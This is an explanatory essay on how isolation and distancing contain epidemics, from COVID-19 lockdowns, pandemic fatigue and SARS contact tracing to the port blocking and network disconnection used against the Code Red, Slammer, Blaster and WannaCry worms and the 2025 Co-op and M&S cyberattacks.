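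Without a vaccine, many of the prevented deaths would only have been postponed, as they may have been in 1918. But the UK approved its first vaccine in December 2020, when between 8% and 22% of people had been infected, depending on the region. Knock and colleagues put R0 at 2.8, which means that the outbreak would not have stopped growing by itself until about 64% were immune. To get there by infection, roughly another half of England's 56 million people would have had to catch the virus. At the fatality rate estimated for the end of the first wave, 0.79%, that would have meant about 220,000 more deaths. (This assumes that the additional infections would have been spread across age groups in the same way as the earlier ones.)

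England didn't avoid all of those deaths. The more transmissible Alpha variant killed tens of thousands of people in the winter of 2020–21, before most people were vaccinated. Later delays were more useful. When the Delta variant appeared in spring 2021, all four UK governments postponed lifting restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first.

Delaying infection lowered the risk of death even for people who caught the virus before they could be vaccinated. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave, as treatment improved and pressure on hospitals eased. That drop took only a few months, but the much larger benefit of vaccination required people to limit their contacts, on and off, for more than a year.

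## How long do people keep to distancing rules?

In March 2020, some of the British government's advisers doubted that people would put up with even a few months of limited contact. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the chief medical and scientific advisers, recommended until 14 and 15 March that restrictions wait until closer to the peak, because they thought the public might tire of the restrictions.

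People gradually moved around more as the pandemic went on, even when the rules stayed the same. It is much less clear that they did so because they were tired of distancing, and adherence fell too slowly to justify delaying the rules at the start.

### The case for waiting

The World Health Organization uses "pandemic fatigue" to mean a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective advice. If people can keep their distance for only a limited number of weeks, a government might want to save those weeks for when most infections would otherwise occur.

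The idea of "behavioural fatigue" had little research behind it in March 2020. In *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*, Wood (2020) quotes Robert West, a psychologist on the government's behavioural advisory group, as saying that the concept does not exist in behavioural science.

Waiting to impose restrictions can also make them last longer. If infections grow at the rate British planners assumed that month, then halve every two weeks during a lockdown, a one-week delay takes about 30 extra days of lockdown to undo. So even someone who was sure that people would tire of the rules had a reason to start early.

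### Surveys and phone data

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of the question. It draws on 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, and phone location data from 124 countries up to early December. Its models adjust for how strict each government's rules were, so a fall in adherence means that people kept their distance less than they had under similar rules in the first 30 days.

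Distancing fell for five to six months and then recovered slightly. The table compares distancing at its lowest point with the first 30 days, and gives the change in mask use by the end of the survey period. The last column also adjusts for whether deaths were rising, how often people searched for COVID online, and the weather.

| Behaviour | Source | Change | Change after further adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
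| Avoiding gatherings and going out | Survey | −15% | −12% |
| Extra time spent at home | Phones | −44% | −35% |
| Reduction in visits to shops and leisure venues | Phones | −46% | −36% |
| Wearing a mask | Survey | +48% | +54% |

Measured in standard deviations, the declines are similar, at 0.76 in the surveys and 0.65 to 0.70 in the phone data. The phone decline looks three times as large in percentage terms, but the percentages have different bases. The survey figure is a share of a score on a five-point scale, on which someone who never kept their distance would presumably still get one point. The phone figures are shares of the initial change in movement.

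Petherick and colleagues suggest that mask use, unlike distancing, rose because masks take little effort and people get used to them, as they do to seat belts. Staying away from friends may get harder over time. Masks were also scarce at first, so better supply probably explains some of the increase. Rules can't explain all of it, since *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* reports that mask use rose even among pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden, where it was not officially recommended.

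Visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and 14.7 in low-income ones as adherence to distancing fell. Financial need therefore does not explain the fall very well either. If people had gone out mainly because they could no longer afford to stay at home, adherence should have fallen furthest in poor countries. But low-income countries had reduced such visits much less to begin with, so their adherence had less room to fall.

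Trust in other people made more difference than trust in institutions. At the lowest point, visits had risen by 15.1 points in countries where people tend to trust strangers and by 24.2 points in the others. Staying at home is easier to justify if you expect your neighbours to do it too.

### Long and strict lockdowns

*Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) looked at 152 countries up to the end of 2020 and found that further restrictions worked less well the more days a country had already spent under strict rules. After 120 days of strict lockdown, consecutive or not, tightening the rules no longer reduced R significantly, and it had a weaker effect on deaths.

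This was partly because the rules had less effect on movement. But later in the year, the same reduction in movement also reduced deaths less, which fatigue with staying at home can't easily explain. Goldstein and colleagues mention safer workplaces, better contact tracing and better treatment as other possible reasons. If people had learned to go out more safely, a lockdown would have reduced their risk less.

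Some of the loss comes much sooner than 120 days. An early version of Joshi and Musalem's (2021) study, *Lockdowns may lose up to half of their impact on mobility*, covered 113 countries and put the loss after one month at up to half. The published version, *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, lowers the figure to one third. It also compares 59 countries and finds that movement tended to rebound more where people had already cut back before the order, but the correlation is weak (−0.23). The comparison somewhat overstates the rebound because it measures from each country's lowest point, and movement can only rise from there.

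From November 2020, each Italian region moved between yellow, orange and red tiers as its outbreak changed, which makes Italy useful for comparing strict rules with mild ones. The yellow tier had a night curfew, and the red tier a general stay-at-home order. *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* (Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin, 2022) tracked movement in all 20 regions until May 2021. Two weeks in the yellow tier raised movement by about 1 percentage point, and two weeks in the red tier by about 3. It describes adherence as falling twice as fast in the strictest tier, which is closer to its results for time spent at home than to those for movement.

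The red tier still kept most of its extra reduction in movement. Movement started about 20 points lower there than in the yellow tier, and at these rates the gap would take around 120 days to close. Delussu and colleagues also found that movement rose generally by more than 15 points over the whole period. The season may explain some of this rise, since Italians have more reasons to go out in May than in November and the model adjusts for infections but not for the weather.

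### Was it fatigue?

Reicher and Drury argue in *Pandemic fatigue* that talk of fatigue misrepresented the public. Writing in January 2021, they cite surveys in which about 90% of people in Britain followed the rules on hygiene, distance and masks most of the time. They also cite a poll in which 85% supported the new lockdown and 77% said it should have come sooner. They think people overestimate rule-breaking because the news covers house parties but not evenings spent at home.

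Their best evidence concerns self-isolation, where adherence really was low. Only about 18% of infected people and their contacts isolated fully. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest, but said they were just as motivated to do so. Many could not work from home or had nobody to do their shopping. The BMJ's *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* (2020), which West co-wrote, adds that self-isolation had been low throughout the pandemic, so growing weariness can't explain the low rate.

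Reicher and Drury report that adherence to self-isolation reached 95% in New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms, food and pet care. Part of their evidence for this is a personal communication from one of the mayor's advisers, and the people who accepted help may have been unusually willing to isolate. They also blame the British government's messages. Ministers encouraged people to go to the pub and return to the office in summer 2020, then complained about the public's behaviour when infections rose.

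Surveys elsewhere give mixed results. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a survey of 20,475 people in the Netherlands, found that adherence was mostly stable between December 2020 and March 2022. Much of the decline that Petherick and colleagues measured had happened before that period began. In the United States, adherence fell in every region from April to November 2020, according to a study cited in *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance*.

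The British surveys and the phone data can both be right. Someone who obeys the rules most of the time in both April and November may still go out more in November, because the rules have exceptions and people learn how to use them. An index of strictness can't capture every exception, so some of the apparent decline in adherence in the phone data was probably legal movement. Survey respondents may also claim to behave better than they do. Measured movement is the safer guide for predicting an epidemic, because whether a meeting is legal doesn't affect how well the virus spreads there.

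Neither kind of data shows why people moved more. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* comes closer to measuring fatigue, using surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. Those who felt more fatigue reported following advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, lowering their motivation also lowered their intention to follow the advice. Fatigue seems to be real, but nobody has shown how much of the extra movement it caused.

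Low compliance in earlier epidemics also had several causes. *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* (Balinska and Rizzo, 2009) reports that compliance in 1918 declined because the initial fear had passed, because isolation was stressful, or simply because the rules were no longer compulsory. In Italy, Tognotti and Dettori describe very low compliance with distancing. People were used to visiting the sick and following coffins to the cemetery, and Milan caused outrage when it began moving its dead at night by lorry and tram.

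### San Francisco's second mask order

San Francisco closed its schools and theatres on 18 October 1918 and made masks compulsory soon afterwards. Most people complied at first, though police arrested about 110 in a single day for wearing no mask or wearing one badly. Photographs showed Mayor James Rolph and the city's health officer, William Hassler, without masks at a boxing match, and both paid fines. At noon on 21 November, sirens signalled that everyone could take their masks off.

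Influenza returned in December. Hassler asked for a new mask order, but merchants and others objected, and the city's supervisors voted it down. By January 1919 cases were much higher, and the supervisors made masks compulsory again from the 17th. This time opponents formed an Anti-Mask League, which drew more than 2,000 people to a public meeting. The supervisors lifted the order on 1 February, when cases were falling.

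San Francisco ended with one of the higher death rates among large American cities, but it would be wrong to blame the League, because gauze masks probably gave little protection. It may have mattered more that the city never closed its schools and theatres a second time. Balinska and Rizzo note that some governments did not reimpose distancing in later waves because of the disruption it had caused the first time.

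This case is some evidence against the view that masks are easy to get used to. The first order had worked well enough politically, but the city had told everyone the emergency was over and then asked them to wear masks again.

### The end of zero-COVID

China kept COVID-19 rare for almost three years by responding to outbreaks with mass testing, compulsory quarantine and lockdowns. For much of that time, most Chinese cities had few restrictions on daily life. But in 2022, the more transmissible Omicron variant made lockdowns longer and more frequent. Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, locked down for roughly two months that spring, and many residents had trouble getting food.

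On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people. Parts of the city had been under restrictions for more than 100 days, and many people believed that barriers had kept residents from escaping. Officials denied this. Protests spread within days to Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. On 7 December, the Chinese government dropped most lockdowns and mass testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home.

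The protests were one of several reasons. The government had already begun to relax the policy on 11 November, local authorities were short of money, and reported infections were at a record high. Controlling Omicron would have required even stricter measures just as people were becoming less willing to accept them.

The virus then infected most of the country within weeks, and the chief epidemiologist of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention said in January 2023 that about 80% of the population had caught it. Xiao and colleagues later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths (range 0.71 to 4.43 million) among people aged 30 and over in December 2022 and January 2023. That is about 1,300 deaths per million of the whole population, close to Hong Kong's toll earlier in 2022. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose when the restrictions ended, although China had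 had nearly two years to vaccinate them.

### Planning for a long disconnection

A plan that only just works on the first day will probably fail later. If R0 is 3 and a lockdown cuts contacts by 80%, R starts at 0.6. If the lockdown then loses a third of its effect in a month, the cut shrinks to 53% and R rises to 1.4. Real outbreaks in 2020 often rebounded more slowly, probably because people who went out again still took some care. The calculation is still a good reason to start with a wide margin and measure contact continuously.

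People also seem to mind how long restrictions last more than how strict they are. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites an experiment in Germany in which acceptance of a lockdown depended mostly on its duration and hardly on how extensive it was. In a Spanish survey, willingness to stay confined also fell as the proposed period grew. These findings favour short, strict measures, even though adherence declines faster when measures are strict.

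If a disconnection has to last, the people who maintain it need support. The Habsburg cordon lasted more than a century. It relied on guards who held land in return for their service, and most people behind it could go about their lives. People who self-isolate have to give up more, often with nothing in return. They also need information. Balinska and Rizzo cite a survey of 129 people quarantined in Taiwan during the 2003 SARS outbreak, in which only 30% felt they had received enough. Keeping computers disconnected also depends on people, since anyone who needs a connection to work has a reason to restore it.

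Governments need to choose the end date of restrictions as carefully as the start date. In a survey of Italians in March 2020, Briscese and colleagues found that people were less willing to keep isolating if an extension was longer than they had expected. A government that can't be sure of a date would probably do better to announce a condition for reopening, such as a vaccination rate among the elderly, and report progress towards it. China set no public booster target for ending zero-COVID, and it reopened during a winter outbreak.

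## When is it enough to isolate only the infected?

If health workers can find infected people quickly enough, they can isolate them instead of locking everyone down. This approach ended the 2003 SARS epidemic. It probably could not have stopped COVID-19 by itself, although the two viruses are related and had a similar R0 at first. The main difference is how much of the spread happens before anyone can notice the infection.

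### Spread before symptoms

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, showed that the success of isolation depends on two numbers. One is R0, and the other is θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. Suppose health workers isolate a fraction ε (epsilon) of patients as soon as they fall ill. Then

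R = R0 × (1 − ε(1 − θ)).

Isolation can only prevent transmission that happens after symptoms appear, which is the share 1 − θ. Even if every patient goes into isolation at the first symptom, R is still R0 × θ, the average number of people each case infects before then. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if R0 × θ is below 1, which means θ must be below 1/R0.

The table applies the formula to four diseases. The SARS values are typical of the ranges that Fraser and colleagues give. The smallpox ranges and the θ for influenza are also theirs. The R0 for influenza is Bajardi and colleagues' estimate for the 2009 pandemic.

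| Disease | R0 | θ | R with 90% isolated | R with everyone isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Early COVID-19 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–0.20 | 0.4–2.8 | 0–2.0 |
| 2009 influenza | 1.75 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.53–0.88 |

At these values, isolating about three-quarters of patients would be enough to control SARS, but COVID-19 cases would keep growing slowly even if isolation were perfect. The 44% comes from a spring 2020 study by He, Lau and colleagues, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 57%. With 90% of patients isolated, that interval gives an R between 0.93 and 1.53, so isolation alone might barely have worked if presymptomatic spread was at the low end.

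In practice, 90% is very hard to reach. If only 18% of COVID-19 patients isolate, which is roughly the share who did so fully in Britain, R falls from 2.5 to just 2.25. (Partial isolation also prevents some infections, so the true effect was probably somewhat larger.)

Fraser and colleagues conclude that influenza would be very difficult to control, even though its figures look surprisingly good. One reason is that they allow for a pandemic strain with a much higher R0 than in 2009. The other is that patients must be isolated quickly, because they are infectious for only three or four days. The formula assumes that people isolate the moment they feel ill, but someone who develops a fever at work may stay until the end of the day. Infections during this delay count towards θ, because isolation comes too late to prevent them. SARS patients became most infectious only five to ten days after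 their first symptoms, so a delay of a day or two did much less harm.

### What contact tracing adds

Contact tracers ask each patient whom they met, then quarantine those people before they can infect others. Quarantine reduces transmission before symptoms appear, which isolating patients cannot do. For early COVID-19, isolating 90% of patients leaves R at 1.24, so tracing would have to prevent about a fifth of the remaining infections to bring R below 1. In simulations by Fraser and colleagues, tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective.

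But tracers can only start from a known case, so when isolation misses a patient, tracing usually misses that patient's contacts too. Tracing therefore helps least when isolation is poor, which is when it is most needed. Fraser and colleagues first treated the two measures as independent, then checked their equations against a simulation of individual people. The equations overestimated the effect of tracing, sometimes substantially, whenever isolation was incomplete.

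### How SARS ended

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from southern China in early 2003 and infected about 8,000 people worldwide. There was no vaccine or proven treatment, but within a few months every affected place had stopped it by isolating patients, protecting hospital staff and tracing contacts. Taiwan was the last to come off the World Health Organization's list of affected areas, on 5 July.

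The five places with the best-known outbreaks used quarantine to very different degrees:

| Place | Cases | People quarantined | Quarantined per case | Share of them who had SARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | about 1,300 | 0.7 | 2.7% |
| Beijing | 2,521 | about 30,000 | 12 | 6.3% (sample) |
| Singapore | 238 | about 7,900 | 33 | under 1% |
| Toronto | 225 | about 23,000 | 103 | no comparable figure |
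| Taiwan | 671 | over 150,000 | over 220 | 0.016% |

The case counts for Beijing and Taiwan come from two companion CDC reports, *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* and *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Singapore's come from *Use of quarantine in the control of SARS in Singapore* (Ooi, Lim and Chew, 2005). The counts use slightly different definitions of a case. Hong Kong's quarantine figure covers only household contacts confined at home, while officials monitored many others without confining them.

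The number of people quarantined per SARS case varied more than 300-fold between places, yet the epidemic ended everywhere, so mass quarantine was probably not decisive. Isolation and hospital hygiene better explain why it ended, because SARS patients were most infectious when they were already seriously ill and often in hospital. Toronto had a second outbreak in May 2003 after hospitals relaxed their precautions too soon. Staff at one hospital had not recognised that some patients had SARS, so they had not isolated them.

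Taiwan quarantined over 150,000 people for SARS and found 24 laboratory-confirmed cases among them, or about one in 6,000. Hsieh, King and colleagues (2005), in *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan*, questioned whether quarantine could have worked, since there was no evidence that people could pass on SARS before they had symptoms. But they found that it helped indirectly, because doctors diagnosed patients significantly sooner if they were already in quarantine when they fell ill, and so could isolate them earlier.

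*Optimizing severe acute respiratory syndrome response strategies* (2007) estimates that Taiwan could have quarantined about 64% fewer people, without making quarantine much less effective, by quarantining only those with a known exposure to a patient. Data from Beijing also support a narrower approach. Among 2,195 quarantined contacts there, Pang and colleagues found SARS in 15.4% of patients' spouses but only 0.36% of their contacts at work or school.

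### How far tracing carried South Korea

South Korea's response to COVID-19 is the best test of contact tracing against a virus that spreads before symptoms appear. The country's first large outbreak began in February 2020 in a religious congregation in Daegu. Daily cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and fell to about ten by late April, without a national lockdown. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, the country had given health officials legal access to phone location and card payment records, which helped them find contacts whom patients could not name.

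By 27 March, tracers had followed 59,073 contacts of 5,706 patients. About 12% of household contacts had caught the virus, compared with 2% of other contacts. In May, an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs reached about 250 known cases before tracing and tens of thousands of tests stopped it.

South Korea achieved this with other measures as well as tracing. It delayed the start of the school year, and from late March the government urged churches, gyms and bars to close. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis of Antiepidemic Policies and Global Situation Assessment of COVID-19* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) puts the country's R slightly below 1 in early April 2020, so a small rise in transmission could have made cases grow again. In December 2020, cases reached about 1,000 a day, and the government ordered restaurants to close early and banned larger private gatherings.

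Still, the combination held the virus back until most people were vaccinated. By the end of 2020, about 900 South Koreans had died of COVID-19, or 18 per million. In February 2022, the Omicron variant overwhelmed the tracers, and the government largely gave up routine tracing. Cases soon exceeded 600,000 in a single day, but by then more than 80% of the population had received two vaccine doses. By the end of 2022, South Korea had recorded about 620 deaths per million, roughly half as many as Hong Kong had in its first few months of Omicron.

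In February 2020, Singapore kept new COVID-19 infections below ten a day while losing only an estimated 0.5% to 4% of monthly economic output, Xu and colleagues report. But by early April, the virus was spreading widely in dormitories for migrant workers, and the government ordered a lockdown. Contact tracing needs enough staff to follow up each case, so a cluster that goes unnoticed for a few weeks can grow too large to trace.

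In simulations by Xu and colleagues, limiting the contacts of exposed people works better than isolating known patients when a city has few cases, for example fewer than ten. Once there are many, focusing on finding and isolating the infected works better. They credit Wuhan's 16 temporary hospitals, where officials could isolate patients away from their families, with helping to reverse the city's epidemic within two weeks. But Wuhan was also under a strict lockdown, so this doesn't show that isolation works by itself.

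### Quarantine for computers

A computer worm has no incubation period, but it can still spread before a defender reacts. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) calculated how fast the defender would have to react. They simulated two ways of containing the Code Red worm, which infected nearly 360,000 web servers in 14 hours in July 2001.

With address blacklisting, the defender drops all traffic from machines known to be infected with a worm. This is the closest equivalent to isolating patients. With content filtering, the defender drops any data containing a recognisable piece of the worm, whichever machine sent it. This is more selective than port blocking, which also stops legitimate traffic to the same service.

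To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes of each new infection. Content filtering had to begin within two hours of the first one.

The 20-minute limit follows from the same condition that applies to diseases. In the simulation, each infected machine tries ten random internet addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion addresses and 360,000 vulnerable machines, so about one attempt in 12,000 succeeds, and an infected machine takes about 20 minutes to find its first victim. If the defender blocks each infected machine before then, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. If the defender takes longer, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

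Content filtering allows more time because the defender has to recognise the worm only once. The number of infected machines can double about nine times during the two hours, but then the filter blocks all of them at once, including any that the defender has not found. If the worm changes its code with every copy, then in the extreme case each infected machine would need its own filter, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

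Faster worms leave much less time to respond. If the worm tries 100 addresses a second, keeping infections to 10% requires blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering has to start within two minutes. These limits assume that every network takes part and that news of an infection reaches them all at once, so real defences would need to be faster still. People are far too slow to meet these limits. Most administrators took 16 days to fix the flaw that Code Red exploited.

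### How many networks have to take part?

When Moore and colleagues simulated outbreaks in which only some networks had filters, the location of the filters mattered more than the number of networks that had them. In each simulation in the table, the filters start blocking Code Red after two hours.

| Networks that filter | Infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | more than 25% |
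| 20 largest internet providers | less than half |
| 40 largest internet providers | less than 5% |

The largest providers carry traffic between other networks, so the top ten cover about 88% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

Against a worm ten times faster than Code Red, even filters at the 100 largest providers can't keep infections below 18%, however quickly they react. Moore and colleagues estimate that these filters miss about 0.3% of routes. By a rough calculation, an infected machine making 100 attempts a second reaches about 700 vulnerable machines in a day. If 0.3% of those attempts get through, it still infects about two others, so the outbreak grows. At Code Red's speed, it would infect only about 0.2 others in a day.

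These results all come from simulation, and Moore and colleagues assumed that a defender could reliably recognise an infected machine. Blacklisting also cuts off healthy machines if detection is wrong, much as Taiwan quarantined thousands of healthy people for each case it found.

Slower isolation may still help with cleaning up afterwards. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that internet providers disconnect infected computers, clean and update them, then let them back online. This would do little against a worm that spreads in minutes, but thousands of machines were still vulnerable six weeks after Code Red appeared. Disconnecting machines like these would leave fewer hosts for the next worm.

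### The Co-op and Marks & Spencer

Two British retailers faced the same choice in April 2025, although their attackers were people and not a worm. The criminals got into both companies by impersonation and wanted to install ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them.

In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital officer, told MPs how the company responded to a cyberattack. On 25 April, the attackers persuaded the company to reset an employee's account, and about an hour later they began to misuse it. The Co-op's systems detected this within minutes, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. By that Sunday, they had restricted remote access.

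This targeted isolation was not enough. The following Thursday, software inside the network was trying to contact a website run by the attackers. The Co-op blocked those contacts, but its machines were contacting about 4,000 websites a minute. Staff could not be sure of recognising every malicious one, so they stopped all communication in the affected part of the network. They kept the block for about a week, rebuilt roughly 40 important systems, and restored service after about two weeks.

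The attackers copied Co-op members' names, addresses and dates of birth but never managed to run the ransomware. They complained to the BBC that the company had disconnected itself (*They yanked their own plug*). The Co-op (2026) estimates that restricting its systems cost it £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit.

Attackers got into Marks & Spencer's (M&S) systems on 17 April, and the company noticed on the 19th. It stopped taking online orders for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attack would reduce profit by about £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show adjusted profit falling from £881.1 million to £671.4 million,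 even with £100 million from insurers. Those figures exclude a further £131.3 million of costs from the attack.

The Co-op may have done better because it disconnected early. But M&S also shut down many of its own systems, although Norman thought the Co-op had probably done so more radically. M&S also had older, more closely connected systems, which made it harder to stop an intruder moving between them. And about a third of its clothing and home sales were online, while the Co-op's online business was on a separate part of its network and kept running.

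The difference in detection time is also uncertain. The attackers claimed to have spent "a while" inside the Co-op's network before anyone noticed, which contradicts Elsey's account. The attackers had reason to boast, and the company to look prepared. Two cases are too few to show how much of the Co-op's faster recovery came from early detection, the wider shutdown or a better-divided network.

### When detection is too slow

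Targeted isolation works only if the defender finds infected hosts before they have each infected an average of one more. If detection is slower than that, the defender has to cut off healthy hosts as well or let the infection spread. Contact tracing makes targeted measures enough in more cases by finding hosts before they become infectious, and content filtering does so by blocking hosts that nobody has found. Neither helps much if the defender can't recognise the infection.

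In a model by Xu and colleagues, strict testing, tracing and quarantine at the start of an outbreak cost at most 4% of economic output. Moderate distancing by everyone costs 20% to 60% and reduces cases by only 30% to 40%, which is too little to make the outbreak shrink. These costs depend on the model's assumptions. Xu and colleagues argue that moderate distancing is the worst choice, but that goes too far, because it still leaves the outbreak smaller than it would otherwise be.

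A blanket cut can also be temporary. New Zealand's first lockdown reduced infections enough that officials could trace the few that appeared later. The Co-op's week-long block similarly gave staff time to find and rebuild the compromised machines. The company could limit the block to one part of its network because it had separated its shops, payments and online business before the attack.

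## Did blocking ports stop internet worms?

An internet provider can cut contact for millions of customers at once by dropping all traffic to the service that a worm attacks. Providers did this against two worms in 2003. Their blocks came too late to prevent Slammer infections, but they cleared the congestion it caused. They probably protected some customers from Blaster. In 2017, a block at the edge of each hospital's network would have kept WannaCry out, but some English hospitals disconnected themselves instead.

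### What a port is

Several programs on a computer usually share one internet connection, so each packet of data carries a port number that identifies the program that should receive it. Web servers traditionally listen on port 80. The domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, uses port 53.

A worm that exploits a flaw in one program has to send its attack to the port where that program listens. If a provider's filter drops every packet addressed to that port, the attack can't cross it, even if nobody has fixed the flaw. But the filter doesn't stop attacks between two machines on the same side of it.

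| Worm | First day | Service attacked | Port | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | Microsoft's database software | 1434 | at least 75,000 |
| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | Windows remote procedure calls, which let one machine run a task on another | 135 | over 100,000 in the first week |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Windows file sharing | 445 | over 200,000 |

### Slammer: too fast to block

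Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. The worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and didn't need a reply, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an average of about 4,000 packets a second per infected machine early in the outbreak.

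There were 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, so about one packet in 57,000 would reach a vulnerable machine. Each infected machine would therefore find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every 10 seconds. The team's original report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Congestion slowed the later stages, but Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites were blocking port 1434 within an hour, but Moore and colleagues conclude that the filters did nothing to limit the worm's spread. To keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines, every network would have had to block the port within about 80 seconds of the first infection.

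The filters were still useful, because most of the harm came from the traffic. Slammer overloaded networks so badly that some cash machines stopped working and airlines cancelled flights, though it didn't steal or delete anything. In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), the network engineer John Kristoff recalls that a handful of infected machines made his university's internet connection essentially unusable. Many networks stayed unstable for hours, until more operators installed filters and took infected machines offline.

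Filters also protected machines from reinfection. Slammer existed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the computer removed it. But at the worm's peak of 55 million packets a second, an average internet address would have received a new copy about every 78 seconds. Without a filter, an administrator had little time to install the patch after restarting.

Moore and colleagues regard Slammer as ideal for filtering because port 1434 carried almost no other important traffic. If the worm had attacked port 53 or port 80, blocking the port could have done more harm than the worm. They add that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped sending packets once it had infected every vulnerable machine. The congestion would then have ended by itself, and administrators might never have found many of the infected machines.

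### Blaster: time to act

The number of machines infected with Blaster doubled about every nine minutes at first. If the worm started from one machine, only about 100 would have been infected by the time of a block one hour later.

Providers also had several weeks' warning. Microsoft announced the flaw and released a patch on 16 July 2003, and the US Department of Homeland Security then advised providers to block ports 135, 137 and 445. The cable company Cox already blocked ports 137 and 445. According to a company notice reposted in *Cox is blocking port 135* (Joey, 2003), Cox expected to block port 135 in all its markets by 10 August, the day before Blaster appeared.

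Other providers followed. On 13 August, *ISP's save the Inet from Blaster?* (Durron, 2003) listed Charter, Comcast and SBC among the companies blocking ports 135, 139 and 445 on at least part of their networks. AOL blocked port 135 too, according to a Wired article quoted in *More ports to block* (2003).

The pseudonymous Durron wondered whether these blocks had saved the internet from something far worse than Slammer. The evidence that they did is thin. Mark Segal, who planned FCI Broadband's network, reported in *Port blocking last resort in fight against virus* (2003) that a block there had significantly cut the company's infection rate. He was seeing many attempts to reach port 135 from outside but few from his own customers. But he wrote this only a day after starting the block, and Blaster's activity across the internet had already begun to fall within eight hours of the outbreak. Researchers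 later saw no Blaster traffic from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet, but could not tell whether filters or a lack of vulnerable machines explained this.

The blocks also left customers exposed to attacks from others on the same provider's network. Blaster started scanning at an address near the infected machine about 40% of the time, so it often attacked customers of the same provider. A Comcast customer quoted by Jack Bates (2003), another network operator, was receiving a steady stream of attempts from fellow customers behind the company's filters. Bates replied that blocking ports inside local networks took more time than it was worth.

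In the discussion Segal had joined, Bates (2003) described his own block as a way to avoid sending "trash" to other people's networks. He did not claim that it made customers secure, since one infected machine inside a local network could infect every vulnerable machine there.

### When the blocks came down

Bates had planned to remove his block within two weeks, but it was still in place on 19 September. Bates (2003), in *Providers removing blocks on port 135?*, explained that without it his customers' machines would catch Welchia, a worm that exploited the same flaw. Welchia's author had designed it to patch the machines it infected, but it generated even more traffic than Blaster. Parts of Bates's network had already had small outbreaks despite the blocks. By then the block mainly protected still vulnerable machines from a second infection.

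Some larger providers seem to have lifted their port blocks sooner. Customers of another provider said that Verizon, Cox and BellSouth were reopening the ports, and complained that their own provider wasn't. Sean Donelan (2003) joked in reply that the first difficulty was finding a provider willing to admit it had any blocks. He wrote that blocks were still widespread but varied by region, and even between circuits in the same city.

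By June 2004 NTL, the UK's largest cable operator, had added eight ports to its block on port 135, including 445 and Slammer's port, 1434, according to *NTL Blocks Ports To Prevent Viruses* (MarkJ, 2004). A customer's test ten years later suggested that Virgin Media, NTL's successor, was still blocking ports 135, 139 and 445.

### WannaCry and the NHS

WannaCry was ransomware that spread like a worm, through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions two months before the attack. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Properly managed firewalls between their networks and the internet would still have protected them, because a firewall can block file-sharing traffic from outside without stopping staff from sharing files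 inside.

Port 445, which carries that traffic, was among the ports Cox and NTL had blocked more than a decade earlier. Any such blocks still in place in May 2017 would have protected home customers from direct attack over the internet, but they could not protect a hospital once the worm was inside N3, the private network that connected NHS sites in England.

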